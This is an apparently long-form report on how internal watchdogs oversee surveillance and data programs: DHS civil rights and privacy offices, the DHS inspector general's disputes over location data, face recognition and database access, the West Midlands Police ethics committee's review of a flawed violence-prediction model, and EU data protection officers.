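CRCL and the Privacy Office fought harder over the National Counterterrorism Center, which collects and analyzes terrorism intelligence from across the government. New federal rules would let the center keep large amounts of data about Americans who weren't suspected of anything. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, Timm wrote for EFF that the center could copy entire government databases, including flight records and lists of casino employees.

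Both offices argued against the rule change. Their department let them object, and it reportedly let the Privacy Office present its case to other agencies at a joint meeting. The other security agencies still wanted the new rules. The White House approved them in secret, and the Attorney General signed them in March 2012.

Here the advisers did most of what critics wanted CRCL to do about laptops. They objected plainly, and in time, to the people making the decision. Their objections failed because those people were officials outside Homeland Security, who had no duty to listen to its advisers. The public also didn't learn of the objections while they could have affected the outcome. The Journal reconstructed the events months later from interviews and from emails it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

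### Sign-off on intelligence reports

CRCL gained its strongest power after the department ignored its objections. In 2009 the department's intelligence staff prepared a bulletin on "right-wing extremism" for police forces. CRCL objected on civil liberties grounds, but the department issued the bulletin anyway. Republicans in Congress were furious, and the department then told CRCL to check its intelligence reports for threats to free speech and other First Amendment rights.

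The office went on to review thousands of reports, and it objected when analysts treated political or religious beliefs as a sign of violence. Sinnar considers this perhaps CRCL's most significant intervention in national security. The work was routine, and much of it was wording changes that no outsider would see, but it gave CRCL a role in every report without having to wait to be consulted.

CRCL gained this power through political pressure rather than argument. It had given the same advice before the bulletin appeared, when the department could have followed it without any drawback. The department's leaders began to value the advice only after members of Congress attacked them for ignoring it. Republicans were unusual allies for a civil rights office, and they were angry about how the department had treated right-wing speech. CRCL could then use the same authority to protect Muslims and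 left-wing protesters, who had less support in Congress at the time.

In other cases, it is harder to tell how much credit CRCL deserves. In 2011 the department suspended a program that had required immigrants from twenty-five mostly Muslim countries to register and undergo extra checks. CRCL reported that the community complaints it passed on had "significantly contributed" to the decision. But senior officials had been considering ending the program since 2006, and newer systems had made it redundant.

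### The dismissals of March 2025

By fiscal 2023 CRCL had 144 employees and a budget of $46 million, and it was processing about 3,000 complaints a year, many about immigration detention. It did not investigate most of these complaints. CRCL staff told advocates that they only logged about 70 percent of complaints in a database to look for patterns, according to *Denouncing Into the Void* (Cuéllar Torres, Horan and Isacson 2026), a report by two groups that work with migrants.

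The remaining cases sometimes brought results. CRCL helped reveal that officials were not tracking the parents and children they separated at the border during the first Trump administration. In July 2024, after a years-long investigation, the department agreed to four of five recommendations on the medical papers migrants should receive when they leave a hospital.

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 with a plan for mass deportation. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, interviewed eight former officials of the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (CRCL) about the weeks that followed. On February 10, more than a dozen Homeland Security officials joined a video call with Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency about a CRCL program that Congress had created to pay for caseworkers who helped immigrants attend court. Homeland Security's acting general counsel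 responded that the government should consider suing under a law against organized crime, which one person present took as a threat.

CRCL tried to make itself less of a target. Its leaders told staff not to open investigations based on news reports, and to leave words such as "however" out of memos because they might sound combative. Staff began to describe their work as keeping the department out of legal trouble. Meanwhile, the department deleted dozens of investigative memos from its website and cut the travel budget for inspecting detention centers to one dollar.

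On March 21 the department told nearly all of CRCL's staff that it was eliminating their jobs. They had to stop work at once and could not leave an automatic email reply for people with open complaints. About 550 investigations were under way. The department also made deep cuts to two offices that helped immigrants, one for people in detention and one for people applying for visas or citizenship.

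Tricia McLaughlin, the department's spokesperson, said the department had to "streamline oversight to remove roadblocks to enforcement", and that the offices often acted as "internal adversaries". Schlanger replied that Congress had created CRCL to slow down operations that threatened civil rights.

McLaughlin's account is hard to reconcile with CRCL's record on policy. One former employee told Sinnar that the office had "zero influence" in most policy areas. CRCL could not halt an operation or punish anyone, but it could make agents answer questions, and former staff said that some agents avoided misconduct because they did not want the paperwork. That paperwork is a real burden for an agency trying to move quickly, but the department offered no evidence of how much enforcement the offices had delayed.

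### The lawsuit and the partial reversal

Three advocacy groups sued in April 2025, arguing that the department could not abolish offices that Congress had created. Under pressure from the suit, the department changed its position, and its officials denied that they wanted to abolish the offices and promised to keep them open with far fewer people. On May 22, Troup Hemenway, acting head of the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (CRCL), told the court that the office would have a head, twenty full-time employees and one person to write its reports.

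The next day, the dismissals took effect, the department announced that it would not close the offices, and Judge Ana Reyes refused to block the cuts. In July she ruled that the groups' request for an injunction was moot, and in March 2026 she declined to reconsider, according to *Challenging the Department of Homeland Security’s Abolishment of Three Key Civil Rights* by Democracy Forward, one of the organizations representing the groups.

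The reversal saved CRCL as a legal entity, but the 2002 law that created the post of civil rights officer did not specify a staff size or budget. The department planned to shrink the offices to their "absolutely irreducible minimum". An agency can apparently make deep cuts to such offices while still claiming to obey the law.

Counts of CRCL's staff vary, partly because some include contractors:

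| Date | People at CRCL |
| --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 147 employees |
| After the dismissals of May 23, 2025 | 3 of the original staff |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| December 2025 | 2 employees, apart from the head and deputy, and the equivalent of 25 to 30 full-time contractors |
| March 2026 | about 40 |

The November and March figures come from The Guardian's reporting, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CIS Ombudsman, DHS Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, and Immigration Detention Ombudsman* (2025) summarizes. Even the highest staff count since the dismissals is barely a quarter of the count before them, in a department with roughly 240,000 employees and a much larger enforcement budget.

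### What the offices still do

CRCL still accepts complaints, but only in English and only through a form on its website. It used to take them by mail and email and in ten other languages. If the person concerned has left ICE custody, CRCL records the complaint but does not investigate it, so deporting someone can prevent an investigation. The Guardian found that CRCL now directly investigates about 3 percent of complaints, down from about 20 percent.

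The office's advice has nearly stopped as well. By February 2026 it had issued no recommendation memos since the dismissals, though it had drafted one. Its latest annual report to Congress covered the year to September 2024. The department told staff in May 2026 that it was closing the detention ombudsman's office for lack of funds, although the law that created that office was still in force.

The Privacy Office was not among the offices the department cut in March 2025. Its legal duties are the same as they were at the time of ADVISE. It reviews and approves privacy impact assessments, checks that the department follows the Privacy Act, and reports on complaints of privacy violations. *DHS Privacy Office Has Made Progress but Faces Continuing Challenges* (Koontz, 2007) describes the review of assessments as one of the office's main responsibilities. The office has no comparable role in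 complaints about violence, medical neglect or discrimination, so it cannot take over CRCL's work.

In May 2025 the Border Patrol sent an injured woman named Judith back to Mexico after surgery without any record of the operation or her medicines, according to Cuéllar Torres and colleagues. Less than a year earlier, the department had promised to give patients those records, which was a success for CRCL. A migrant shelter filed a complaint with CRCL, and a senator's office asked about the case. Seven months later CRCL replied that it had closed the complaint without investigating.

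## Homeland Security's inspector general: phone location data, face recognition and blocked databases

Homeland Security's inspector general has stronger legal powers than the department's privacy and civil rights offices. In 2023 the inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without the privacy review required by law. Within months, two said they had stopped. But in 2025 the department gave immigration officers a face recognition app without a full privacy review. By early 2026 the department had also blocked the inspector general's staff from databases they needed for audits and criminal investigations.

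### How agencies buy phone locations

Many phone apps, including weather apps and games, record the phone's location and send it to advertising companies. Data brokers buy these records, combine them and sell access to the result, which Homeland Security calls "commercial telemetry data". The records carry an advertising number instead of a name, but if a phone is at one house at night and one office on weekdays, it is usually easy to connect to its owner. An agent with a subscription can pick a place and a time, see which phones were there, and trace where one of them went before and after.

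In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to demand a long record of a phone's movements from the telephone company. Agencies buy similar records from brokers without one. In FedScoop's *ICE says it's stopped using commercial telemetry data*, Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation called this the "government credit card exception". He said courts had not yet ruled on the practice, partly because the government is secretive.

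### The 2023 audit

The inspector general's audit, published in September 2023, covered CBP, ICE and the Secret Service. All three had bought location data without following the E-Government Act and the department's own rules on privacy impact assessments, and none had written adequate policies on how its staff could use the data.

In fiscal 2019 and 2020, ICE had nine contracts and access to two location databases, which its staff searched more than 16,000 times. At CBP, the auditors learned that one employee had used the data to track coworkers without an investigative purpose.

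The inspector general recommended that ICE stop using the data until it had an approved assessment. ICE refused. It planned to keep using the data while it finished the paperwork, which it expected to do in early 2024, and promised to reduce the privacy risks in the meantime. The inspector general had no power to do more than answer that the recommendation would stay "open and unresolved" until ICE either completed the assessment or stopped using the data.

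The inspector general also recommended a single policy on location data for the whole department, which the department expected to finish by June 2024. AI Analytics (2026) found the recommendation still listed as open on September 9, 2026, more than two years after that date, though the department may have worked on a policy in the meantime.

### Whether the purchases stopped

CBP ended its contract after fiscal 2023, which closed two days after the audit's date. A few months later, an ICE spokesperson told FedScoop ICE no longer used the data either. The Secret Service would not discuss its methods, but its spokesperson said the inspector general considered the agency's part of the audit resolved.

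It is hard to know how much of this the audit caused. CBP had probably seen the findings in draft, but ICE had told the inspector general that it would continue. By the time ICE changed course, senators from both parties had proposed a law requiring court approval for such purchases, and the Federal Trade Commission had acted against brokers' sales of location data.

CBP eventually got its privacy impact assessment in August 2024, after the searches had ended. The public notice from DHS (2024) described a "short-term collection" that had run for nearly five years, from December 2018 to September 2023.

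ICE seems to have resumed buying phone location data in 2025. That September, the news site 404 Media reported that ICE had bought access to a tool that draws on location data from hundreds of millions of phones. ICE had stopped voluntarily, so it could start again, and the department-wide policy that might have set conditions was still unfinished. In a January 2026 letter, Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine asked the inspector general to audit the department's immigration-related purchases for violations of privacy law (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026).

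### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people by photographing their faces or fingerprints. According to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that opposes the app, it runs on technology from the Japanese company NEC and shows the officer a name and other biographical details. The department launched it in spring 2025, and the public found out in June, when 404 Media published leaked emails. One contained instructions for ICE's deportation staff to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know" (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2025).

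Identifying people on the street is harder than checking faces at an airport. An airport checkpoint camera compares a traveler's face with the photo on their identity document. On the street, the officer may have no document to check, so the software searches a very large collection of photos for the closest match, which may be someone else. Wired's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* concluded from government records that the app was not designed to identify people reliably on the street. By one estimate, officers had used it more than 100,000 times.

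The app did receive a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that privacy staff use to decide whether a program needs a full privacy impact assessment. According to the analysis, officers do not let people opt out, and the department keeps the data for fifteen years, even for US citizens. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, raised both points in November 2025 when it and other groups asked the department's chief privacy officer to end the app's use.

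The analysis concluded that the app needed a privacy impact assessment. According to EPIC, ICE never carried one out for the app itself. The privacy officers of CBP and ICE, the two agencies that were going to use the app, decided how to handle the requirement. Wired reported that the app won approval only after the department had abandoned its own privacy rules. That same spring, the department dismissed nearly all the staff of its civil rights office.

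ICE says it complies with privacy law. Biometric Update, a trade publication, wrote that this claim would be hard to reconcile with the threshold analysis if a court or an auditor compared them. Chicago and Illinois have sued the department over the app, but CBP and ICE were still using it in June 2026.

The missing assessment mattered much less for Mobile Fortify than it had for ADVISE, which hardly anyone in the department wanted. Two agencies under pressure to arrest more people supported Mobile Fortify, and it went ahead without the assessment.

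### Audits of biometric tools

By December 2026 the inspector general had finished one audit of face recognition, at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. The audit had begun by February 2025 (Bielby, 2025, *US Inspector General to audit TSA's use of facial recognition technology*). The office published only a summary, in September 2026, because the detailed findings are secret. It found a "significant weakness" in the protection of passengers' data (quoted in Cope and Ladun, 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*). According to *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026), a company that supplied the checkpoint equipment could extract images of travelers' passports and driver's licenses without TSA's knowledge.

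A second audit, which began on February 4, 2026, is more relevant to Mobile Fortify. It examines how the department collects personal and biometric data for immigration enforcement, and whether it manages, shares and secures that data lawfully. Inspector General Cuffari (2026) told Warner and Kaine that the audit would address several of their questions about purchases.

In *Oversight Reviews of DHS Immigration Enforcement Programs and Operations* (2026), the DHS inspector general's office declined to promise a completion date for the audit, partly because the timing depended on access to information. In April, a partial government shutdown forced the office to pause about 85 percent of its audits and reviews, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). The office does not appear to have published a report on the audit by early December.

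### The eleven refusals

On March 2, 2026, Joseph Cuffari wrote to congressional leaders that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. He attached a list of eleven refusals, which fall into four groups:

| What the department did | Systems affected | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused direct access, in some cases offering extracts instead | Three CBP databases on border crossings and immigration enforcement, TSA's Secure Flight and an ICE data system | 5 |
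| Withdrew access that the office already had | ICE's main enforcement database and a database of people eligible for classified information | 2 |
| Refused access to a counterintelligence database | The same database, once for a criminal investigation and once for an audit | 2 |
| Refused to complete a clearance | Two secret programs that belong to agencies outside the department | 2 |

The dispute began before President Trump returned to office. DHS OIG had complained of delays and denials since fall 2021, and Cuffari's staff asked for one of the CBP databases ten days before the inauguration. But both withdrawals of existing access came in late 2025.

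### Extracts that auditors cannot check

TSA refused the auditors direct access to Secure Flight, its system for checking airline passengers against watchlists, and gave them extracts instead. The DHS Office of Inspector General said the auditors could not validate the extracts.

An auditor who asks for a list of every passenger TSA selected for extra screening in June might receive 40,000 rows. The auditor could check the list for duplicates and impossible dates, but would have to compare it with the database to find out whether another 2,000 passengers were missing. The agency's staff might have left them out on purpose or written the search badly. Justice Department lawyers similarly overlooked the FBI's "participants" filter because the logs they received did not record its use.

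Extracts also limit auditors to subjects they already know to ask about. CBP would provide only predefined extracts from its Unified Immigration Portal, which records arrests, detentions and releases. Cuffari's staff wanted to watch those records as they changed, to notice new problems and decide what to audit next. They had used ICE's main enforcement database in a similar way for about ten years, until ICE ended their access in November 2025 at CBP's request.

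Agencies have reason to limit who can log in, because these databases hold sensitive information about millions of people and authorized users sometimes abuse their access, as the CBP employee who tracked coworkers did. But an agency can give auditors read-only accounts and log every search they run, which is probably no riskier than sending them large files.

### Requests that reveal a suspect

Criminal investigators also need standing access to keep their inquiries secret. The department's Integrated Security Management System contains detailed information about employees and contractors eligible to see classified material. Until September 29, 2025, Cuffari's investigators could look people up in it without telling anyone. Since then they have had to make a separate request each time, which reveals whom they are interested in. An official who handles the request may know the suspect and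 could warn them.

Cuffari considered the denial of access to the counterintelligence database particularly serious. In early 2025 another law enforcement agency asked his office to join a criminal investigation with national security implications. His investigators requested access to the database in April. In July the department agreed to grant access if the Director of National Intelligence authorized it, and the office obtained that authorization on September 5.

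The department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which controls the database, still refused. Cuffari rejected the department's proposed conditions, which would have required him to reveal details of the case to people who might be connected to the suspects or allegations. He also pointed out that anyone who learned of his investigators' steps could become a witness in a later prosecution.

### Clearances that the department would not complete

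Even people with high clearances need separate permission to see some intelligence programs. The agency that owns the program decides whom to approve, and those people then receive a formal briefing called an "indoctrination". At Homeland Security, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis gives these briefings. Cuffari called the step "purely ministerial", meaning that once the owner has approved someone, the office has no decision left to make.

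In 2025 an outside agency approved Cuffari for access to one of these programs. He wanted the information for a review of how the Secret Service handles intelligence about threats, which he had opened after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024. From September 2025 the intelligence office refused to brief him. In November a second agency approved his staff for access to another program for a criminal investigation, and the intelligence office refused to brief them too. The need to protect secrets is a weak defense of these refusals, because the agencies that owned the secrets had already agreed to share them.

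### The department's answer

Cuffari asked Secretary Kristi Noem for help in December 2025. The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied on January 30 that the inspector general's office would first have to justify its requests according to "six distinct variables". He accused the office of wanting "continuous, unlimited, and real time access" to every information system and suggested it might go on "fishing expeditions". According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Percival also wrote that Cuffari would be acting in "bad faith" if he complained to Congress about access.

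Noem told the House Judiciary Committee on March 4 that Cuffari could see anything if he submitted a "scoping memo", as every other inspector general did, according to *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he's been 'systematically obstructed'* (2026), an article from The Hill reposted by QOSHE. The department then said, more narrowly, that it required the memo for classified databases, and that much of the information in them belonged to other intelligence agencies.

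Cuffari denied asking for unlimited access. His office already told the department the subject, scope and objective of each audit in writing at the start, but would not disclose the details of criminal investigations. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, supported him on this point, saying that in five years he had never considered giving his department a scoping memo for an investigation or heard of another inspector general doing so.

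The department's argument is strongest for classified information, which a Secretary may lawfully withhold by giving written notice, but Noem had not given that notice. Secrecy also does not explain why the department withheld ordinary immigration databases. Justice Department lawyers in the earlier dispute at least relied on statutes that restricted disclosure, but Cuffari said Percival cited no law that expressly limited the inspector general's access.

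In 2024 a panel made up mostly of fellow inspectors general found that Cuffari had abused his authority and committed substantial misconduct, mainly over an outside investigation of former employees who had questioned his qualifications. The panel recommended discipline up to removal, but President Biden took no action. These findings are a reason to be careful with Cuffari's account of people's motives. They matter less for the refusals, which he listed with dates and which the department mostly tried to justify.

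### The threat to end inquiries

Percival had also repeatedly reminded Cuffari's office that the Secretary could stop some of its inquiries, and had asked for a list of everything it was working on, including criminal investigations. Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, called one reminder an "implied, unspoken threat". The department's spokesperson replied that Congress could change the law if it disliked it, according to Government Executive's *DHS implies it will stop certain oversight investigations, senator alleges* (2026). Percival said that neither he nor Noem had tried to halt an investigation, and that he wanted the list so that she could judge whether she should ever halt one.

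A Secretary can benefit from the power to stop an inquiry without using it. Congress receives a notice if she stops one, but not if the inspector general avoids a sensitive subject as too risky. Duckworth suspected this was why the office had not done more about immigration officers' use of force. She may have been right, though on the day of her letter the office announced that it had eight immigration reviews under way, including one on how ICE investigates complaints of excessive force.

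### After the letter

Cuffari's letter received some support from both parties. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, told Noem at a hearing that the department's conduct was "stonewalling", according to Raw Story's *Noem accused in scathing letter of 'systematic obstruction'*. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee, opened an inquiry. Markwayne Mullin replaced Noem as Secretary later that month.

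Meanwhile, the department had blocked a finished audit. Cuffari's investigators had tried to get simulated weapons and explosives past airport screeners, and reported serious weaknesses in November 2025. The department classified a key finding as top secret and restricted it to thirteen people Noem had chosen. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that TSA's leaders were not among them, so the agency that had to fix the problem could not discuss it with the auditors. Noem told lawmakers that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but Cuffari wrote in March that his office had received no evidence of this.

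Records can also become unavailable without a formal refusal. Auditors were investigating why Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) staff had skipped Florida homes with Trump signs after a hurricane in 2024, and wanted to check for similar incidents in other disasters. They asked for the records in March 2025, but FEMA delayed. In September the contractor shut down the system that held them because Noem had not acted on a request to fund its contract, according to Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (2026). As a result, the auditors could not determine whether staff had also skipped homes in other disasters.

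In June 2026 Cuffari's office announced new reviews of deaths and use of force in immigration detention. Mullin had promised at his confirmation hearing to end Noem's rule that she personally approve any spending above $100,000, but it is unclear whether he has restored the inspector general's access to the databases.

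## The West Midlands Police ethics committee and a tool to predict serious violence

West Midlands Police, the British force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, sends its data projects to an ethics committee before using them, whereas Homeland Security's inspector general audited the purchases of phone location data after agents had already searched it thousands of times. In November 2019 the committee reviewed a machine-learning tool that scored people on how likely they were to commit serious violence. Four months later the developers reported a coding error that had made the tool look much more accurate than it was. They built a new version, and in July 2020, when neither version had gone into use, the committee unanimously advised rejecting it.

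### How the committee works

The committee advises the chief constable, who runs the force, and the police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the chief constable. The commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019) call for two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant, four local residents, and people from a human rights group and a crime prevention organization. The police and the commissioner's office also have a seat each, but neither representative may chair the committee. Marion Oswald, an academic who studies how police use algorithms, has been chair for most of the committee's existence.

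The commissioner appoints most members to three-year terms, with the chief constable's agreement. The members are unpaid. The commissioner and the chief constable can remove a member if they both reasonably think this is in the public interest, but they must give the member written reasons.

About a week before each meeting, members receive briefing papers, which are mostly the developers' descriptions of their projects. The developers present the project, answer questions and then leave the room. The committee can ask for more information or advise approval, approval with minor or major amendments, or rejection. It can also review a tool's results later and advise a different approach.

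The committee cannot stop a project. The chief constable must "have regard to" its advice but does not have to follow it. If the chief constable decides not to, they must tell the committee and ordinarily explain why. In very exceptional circumstances, such as those involving national security, the chief constable can withhold a project from the committee, but must tell the commissioner the reasons.

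Most of the committee's papers, minutes and advice are published online. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2023) lists documents from seven meetings between December 2020 and February 2023. Outsiders can therefore read what members asked and how the developers replied, which is rarely possible with the advisory offices at Homeland Security.

### What the tool predicted

The tool, called "Most Serious Violence", came from the National Data Analytics Solution, a project that West Midlands Police led for several forces with money from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Staff from the consulting firm Accenture worked on it. For each person already in police records, the tool estimated the chance that they would commit their first serious violent offense with a gun or knife within the next two years.

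According to the National Data Analytics Solution's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), the tool used crime reports, intelligence reports, custody records and data on organized crime groups. The developers turned these into more than twenty indicators. Some described a person's history, such as age, past arrests and how long ago they were first a victim of crime. Others measured the person's links to other people in the records, or counted mentions of the word "knife" in intelligence reports. The developers left out ethnicity, gender and location to reduce bias.

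The developers trained the model on records from before 2014 and tested it on later ones. It flagged a small group as high risk. Of that group, 54 percent in the West Midlands and 74 percent in West Yorkshire were later charged with serious violence. The share of flagged people who do what the model predicts is called precision.

The briefing note to the committee described the tool as nearly ready for use. It stated that "inaccurate forecasts will have minimal impact on individual rights", because officers would treat a score as one piece of information among several.

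### Why a rare crime produces many false alarms

The West Midlands records covered 2,427,693 people, of whom 1,317, or about one in 1,840, went on to commit a first serious violent offense within two years. A rule that flagged nobody would be correct for 99.95 percent of these people but useless, because it would miss everyone who went on to offend.

Suppose a tool were much better than the real one, catching 90 percent of future offenders and correctly clearing 99 percent of everyone else. It would catch about 1,185 offenders, but it would also flag about 24,260 other people, which is 1 percent of the remaining 2.4 million. More than 95 percent of the people it flagged would not go on to commit the predicted crime.

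Developers can shorten the list by flagging only people with very high scores, but the tool then misses more offenders. The National Data Analytics Solution's *NDAS An overview* (2019) gave the committee these results for the West Midlands, from before anyone knew about the coding error:

| Cut-off score | People flagged | Later charged | False alarms | Precision | Share of offenders caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
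| 60% | 2,016 | 371 | 1,645 | 18.4% | 30.8% |
| 70% | 705 | 240 | 465 | 34.0% | 19.9% |
| 80% | 200 | 101 | 99 | 50.5% | 8.4% |
| 82% | 136 | 74 | 62 | 54.4% | 6.1% |

The 54 percent figure comes from the strictest cut-off, at which the model missed about 94 percent of offenders. It correctly flagged 74 people and wrongly flagged 62, so it made twelve fewer mistakes than a rule that flagged nobody.

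Most of the 62 people wrongly flagged had some link to crime. The police later suspected eight of serious violence but did not charge them. Another 53 were involved in other crimes, but those 53 may include victims. In West Yorkshire, 28 of the people wrongly flagged were involved in other crimes, only 14 of them as offenders.

### What the committee asked in November 2019

Superintendent Nick Dale presented the tool and defended its precision. He argued that only about 0.05 percent of the starting population would commit the offense, compared with more than half of the people on the tool's list, and that this gave the police an "unprecedented opportunity" to help people before they hurt someone. If the figures had been right, the list would have been a real improvement on picking names at random.

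According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2019), the members wanted a different comparison. They asked how many of the people the tool flagged were already known to officers as dangerous, since it would add little if it only repeated what the police knew. Dale answered that his team had not yet finished reviewing the flagged people.

Almost all the members thought 54 percent was very low. They warned that intervening because of a false alarm could be very harmful and asked for more work on the errors. They also wanted limits on how officers could use a score, and a way for people to challenge it. They had seen no legal advice on the model. The project had a data protection impact assessment, the British counterpart of a privacy impact assessment, but this tool did not have its own.

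The committee voted unanimously to ask for more information. Members had good reason to doubt that the tool was useful, but the precision figure they were still debating was wrong.

### Who found the error

In March 2020 the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) told the committee that its own developers had found a coding error in the definition of the training dataset, the records from which the model learned. They found it while preparing the tool for use and checking how changes to its indicators affected the results. After correcting the error, they concluded that they could not identify people before a first gun or knife offense "with any degree of precision".

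The committee could hardly have found the error, because it worked from documents and presentations, without direct access to the code or data. A technical expert with no role in the project had reviewed the model for the developers' contractor before the November meeting. The briefing note lists the expert's recommendations, which included trying other kinds of model, but no coding error. The developers had also promised an independent evaluation but were still looking for someone to do it.

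The papers also do not show that the committee's questions prompted the discovery. Members had asked for more analysis of false alarms, but the developers attributed the discovery to their own preparations. The committee's request for more information may have helped delay the launch, though the technical work was also unfinished.

Some members praised the team for checking its own work. One called the error a "stark reminder" of the danger, since a faulty model could have led to sanctions against people the police had no reasonable basis to suspect. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020), the developers replied that they would have made every effort to avoid coercive action based on the model alone.

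Another member asked why the team had started looking for a new version before working out why the first had failed. The committee then advised the developers to consider whether police data leaves out too much to support this kind of prediction at all, a problem that could remain even if the program were correct.

### The new version and the vote to reject it

In July the developers confirmed that the original model's true precision was "significantly lower" than 54 percent in the West Midlands and 74 percent in West Yorkshire. They had tried five definitions of the crime to predict, and precision was highest when the crime did not have to be a first offense or involve a gun, knife, or any other weapon. The new version therefore predicted serious violence of any kind, including by people who had committed it before.

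This made the task easier. The National Data Analytics Solution (2020) put the chance that a person picked at random from about 400,000 people would be such an offender at 1.9 percent. Even so, the new version was less precise than the team had believed the old one to be. It was also less useful, because many of the people with the highest scores already had long police histories, and the police had often tried to steer them away from violence. The committee had worried about this in November.

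The developers now proposed to use the tool alongside lists that the police drew up anyway. They tested this on a copy of the method that Project Guardian, a local program against youth violence, used to choose people for help:

| Group | People | Committed serious violence within two years | Did so with a knife |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone on the Guardian list | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 (12%) |
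| Those the tool also rated as elevated risk | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |

The tool did slightly better than random selection. Choosing 29 of the 65 people at random would find, on average, about eleven who later committed serious violence, two fewer than the tool found. The developers called the results preliminary because they came from a single set of old records, and said the model was not ready for use.

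At the meeting, one member complained that the committee had raised the same concerns from the beginning and that the project was going ahead "no matter what". Several others agreed. Dale replied that the model would not proceed without the committee's consideration, which is weaker than a promise to wait for its approval.

The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) gives three reasons for the committee's unanimous vote to reject. The developers had not shown that the tool improved on existing decisions, had not explained why its precision was good enough, and had no detailed safeguards against unfair or coercive treatment of young people. The committee noted that it had raised these points more than once without getting a clear answer.

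The National Data Analytics Solution (2022) listed the serious violence model as paused in its paper for the November 2021 meeting. The committee had some influence, because the developers still wanted to improve the second version when the committee advised them to stop. But the coding error had already removed the best argument for the tool. The force never had to choose between the committee's advice and a tool that seemed to work, so the case doesn't show which the chief constable would have chosen.

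### How the developers received advice on other tools

The committee was willing to support some predictive tools. With minor amendments, it supported another tool from the same project, which searched police reports for signs of modern slavery. The developers accepted some of the committee's requests, but they would not seek legal advice from outside the police or guarantee that immigration officials would never receive information from the tool. When the committee asked them to involve groups that help victims, they arranged briefings, which members thought fell well short of giving those groups a say in the design.

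The developers did agree to explain errors as numbers of people, and their reply showed why this was needed. They wrote that the tool's recall, the share of real cases it finds, was 60.6 percent, but also that it failed to identify 17 percent of cases. That recall means the tool misses 39.4 percent of cases, so the 17 percent must be a share of something else.

The serious violence project changed direction in 2021, when its developers proposed a new violent crime tool. The National Data Analytics Solution's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note NDAS VC Prep for June Submission* (2021) contrasts the tool with the earlier attempt to pick out likely offenders. The committee reviewed the tool's dashboard that November. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2022) records a member's concern that officers might see that someone was vulnerable but not refer them for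 help. Members also learned that the police never updated the original reliability grades on intelligence reports.

The force's own lab meanwhile worked on predicting where violence would happen. In July 2020 the committee asked for more information about the lab's knife crime model, because members feared it would repeat biases in the data and lead to aggressive policing. Testing began in November 2021, and by June 2022 the force was trialing one model for knife crime and another for serious violence (West Midlands Police, 2022). The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes the knife crime model as a guide for deciding where to patrol.

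Scoring of individuals also continued. Another of the lab's models estimated which low-level offenders, from a database of 200,000, were likely to commit more harmful crimes. It went to a pilot, according to The Next Web's *UK police are using AI to predict who could become violent criminals*. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes* (2019) record that the committee had discussed an offender management model at its second formal meeting.

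In 2023 the lab returned to studying the events that lead people into serious violence. This time West Midlands Police's *Serious Violence Precursors* (2023) ruled out using the analysis for operational decisions about individuals, and said the lab would address major amendments the committee had requested.

### The committee since 2024

The committee's access to senior officers seems to have weakened. The deputy chief constable attended in November 2019, but in March 2024 Oswald asked whether any senior police representative would attend future meetings. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) also mentions BRAID, an academic project that planned to interview members and study how effective the committee was.

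The committee also depends on the commissioner's office, whose powers the government tried to transfer to the regional mayor. The commissioner won a court case against the transfer, and the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) shows that the committee met as usual in June 2024.

The committee, now called the Ethics Panel, appears to be still at work in 2026 and has also reviewed large language models. In December 2025 West Midlands Police said it was using four machine-learning models and referred a member of the public to the panel's published papers for details. The panel's formal power has not grown. Its annual report, from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, says the police and the commissioner give its advice "due consideration" and then make "their own independent decisions".

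## Data protection officers at Europol and Frontex

Like the West Midlands ethics committee, the data protection officers inside EU agencies can only advise. But the EU officers have the backing of an outside regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which can give an agency binding orders.

In 2021, the data protection officer at Frontex, the EU's border agency, objected to a plan to collect much more data about migrants. The agency's board adopted the plan anyway, then withdrew it after the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asked for changes and journalists published the officer's objections. In January 2022, the EDPS ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data on people with no established link to crime. Less than six months later, a new law let Europol keep much of it.

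### The officer's guarantees and the regulator's powers

An agency may not give its data protection officer instructions on how to do the job or penalize the officer for doing it. The agency must involve the officer properly and in good time in every matter that concerns personal data, but management does not have to follow the officer's advice.

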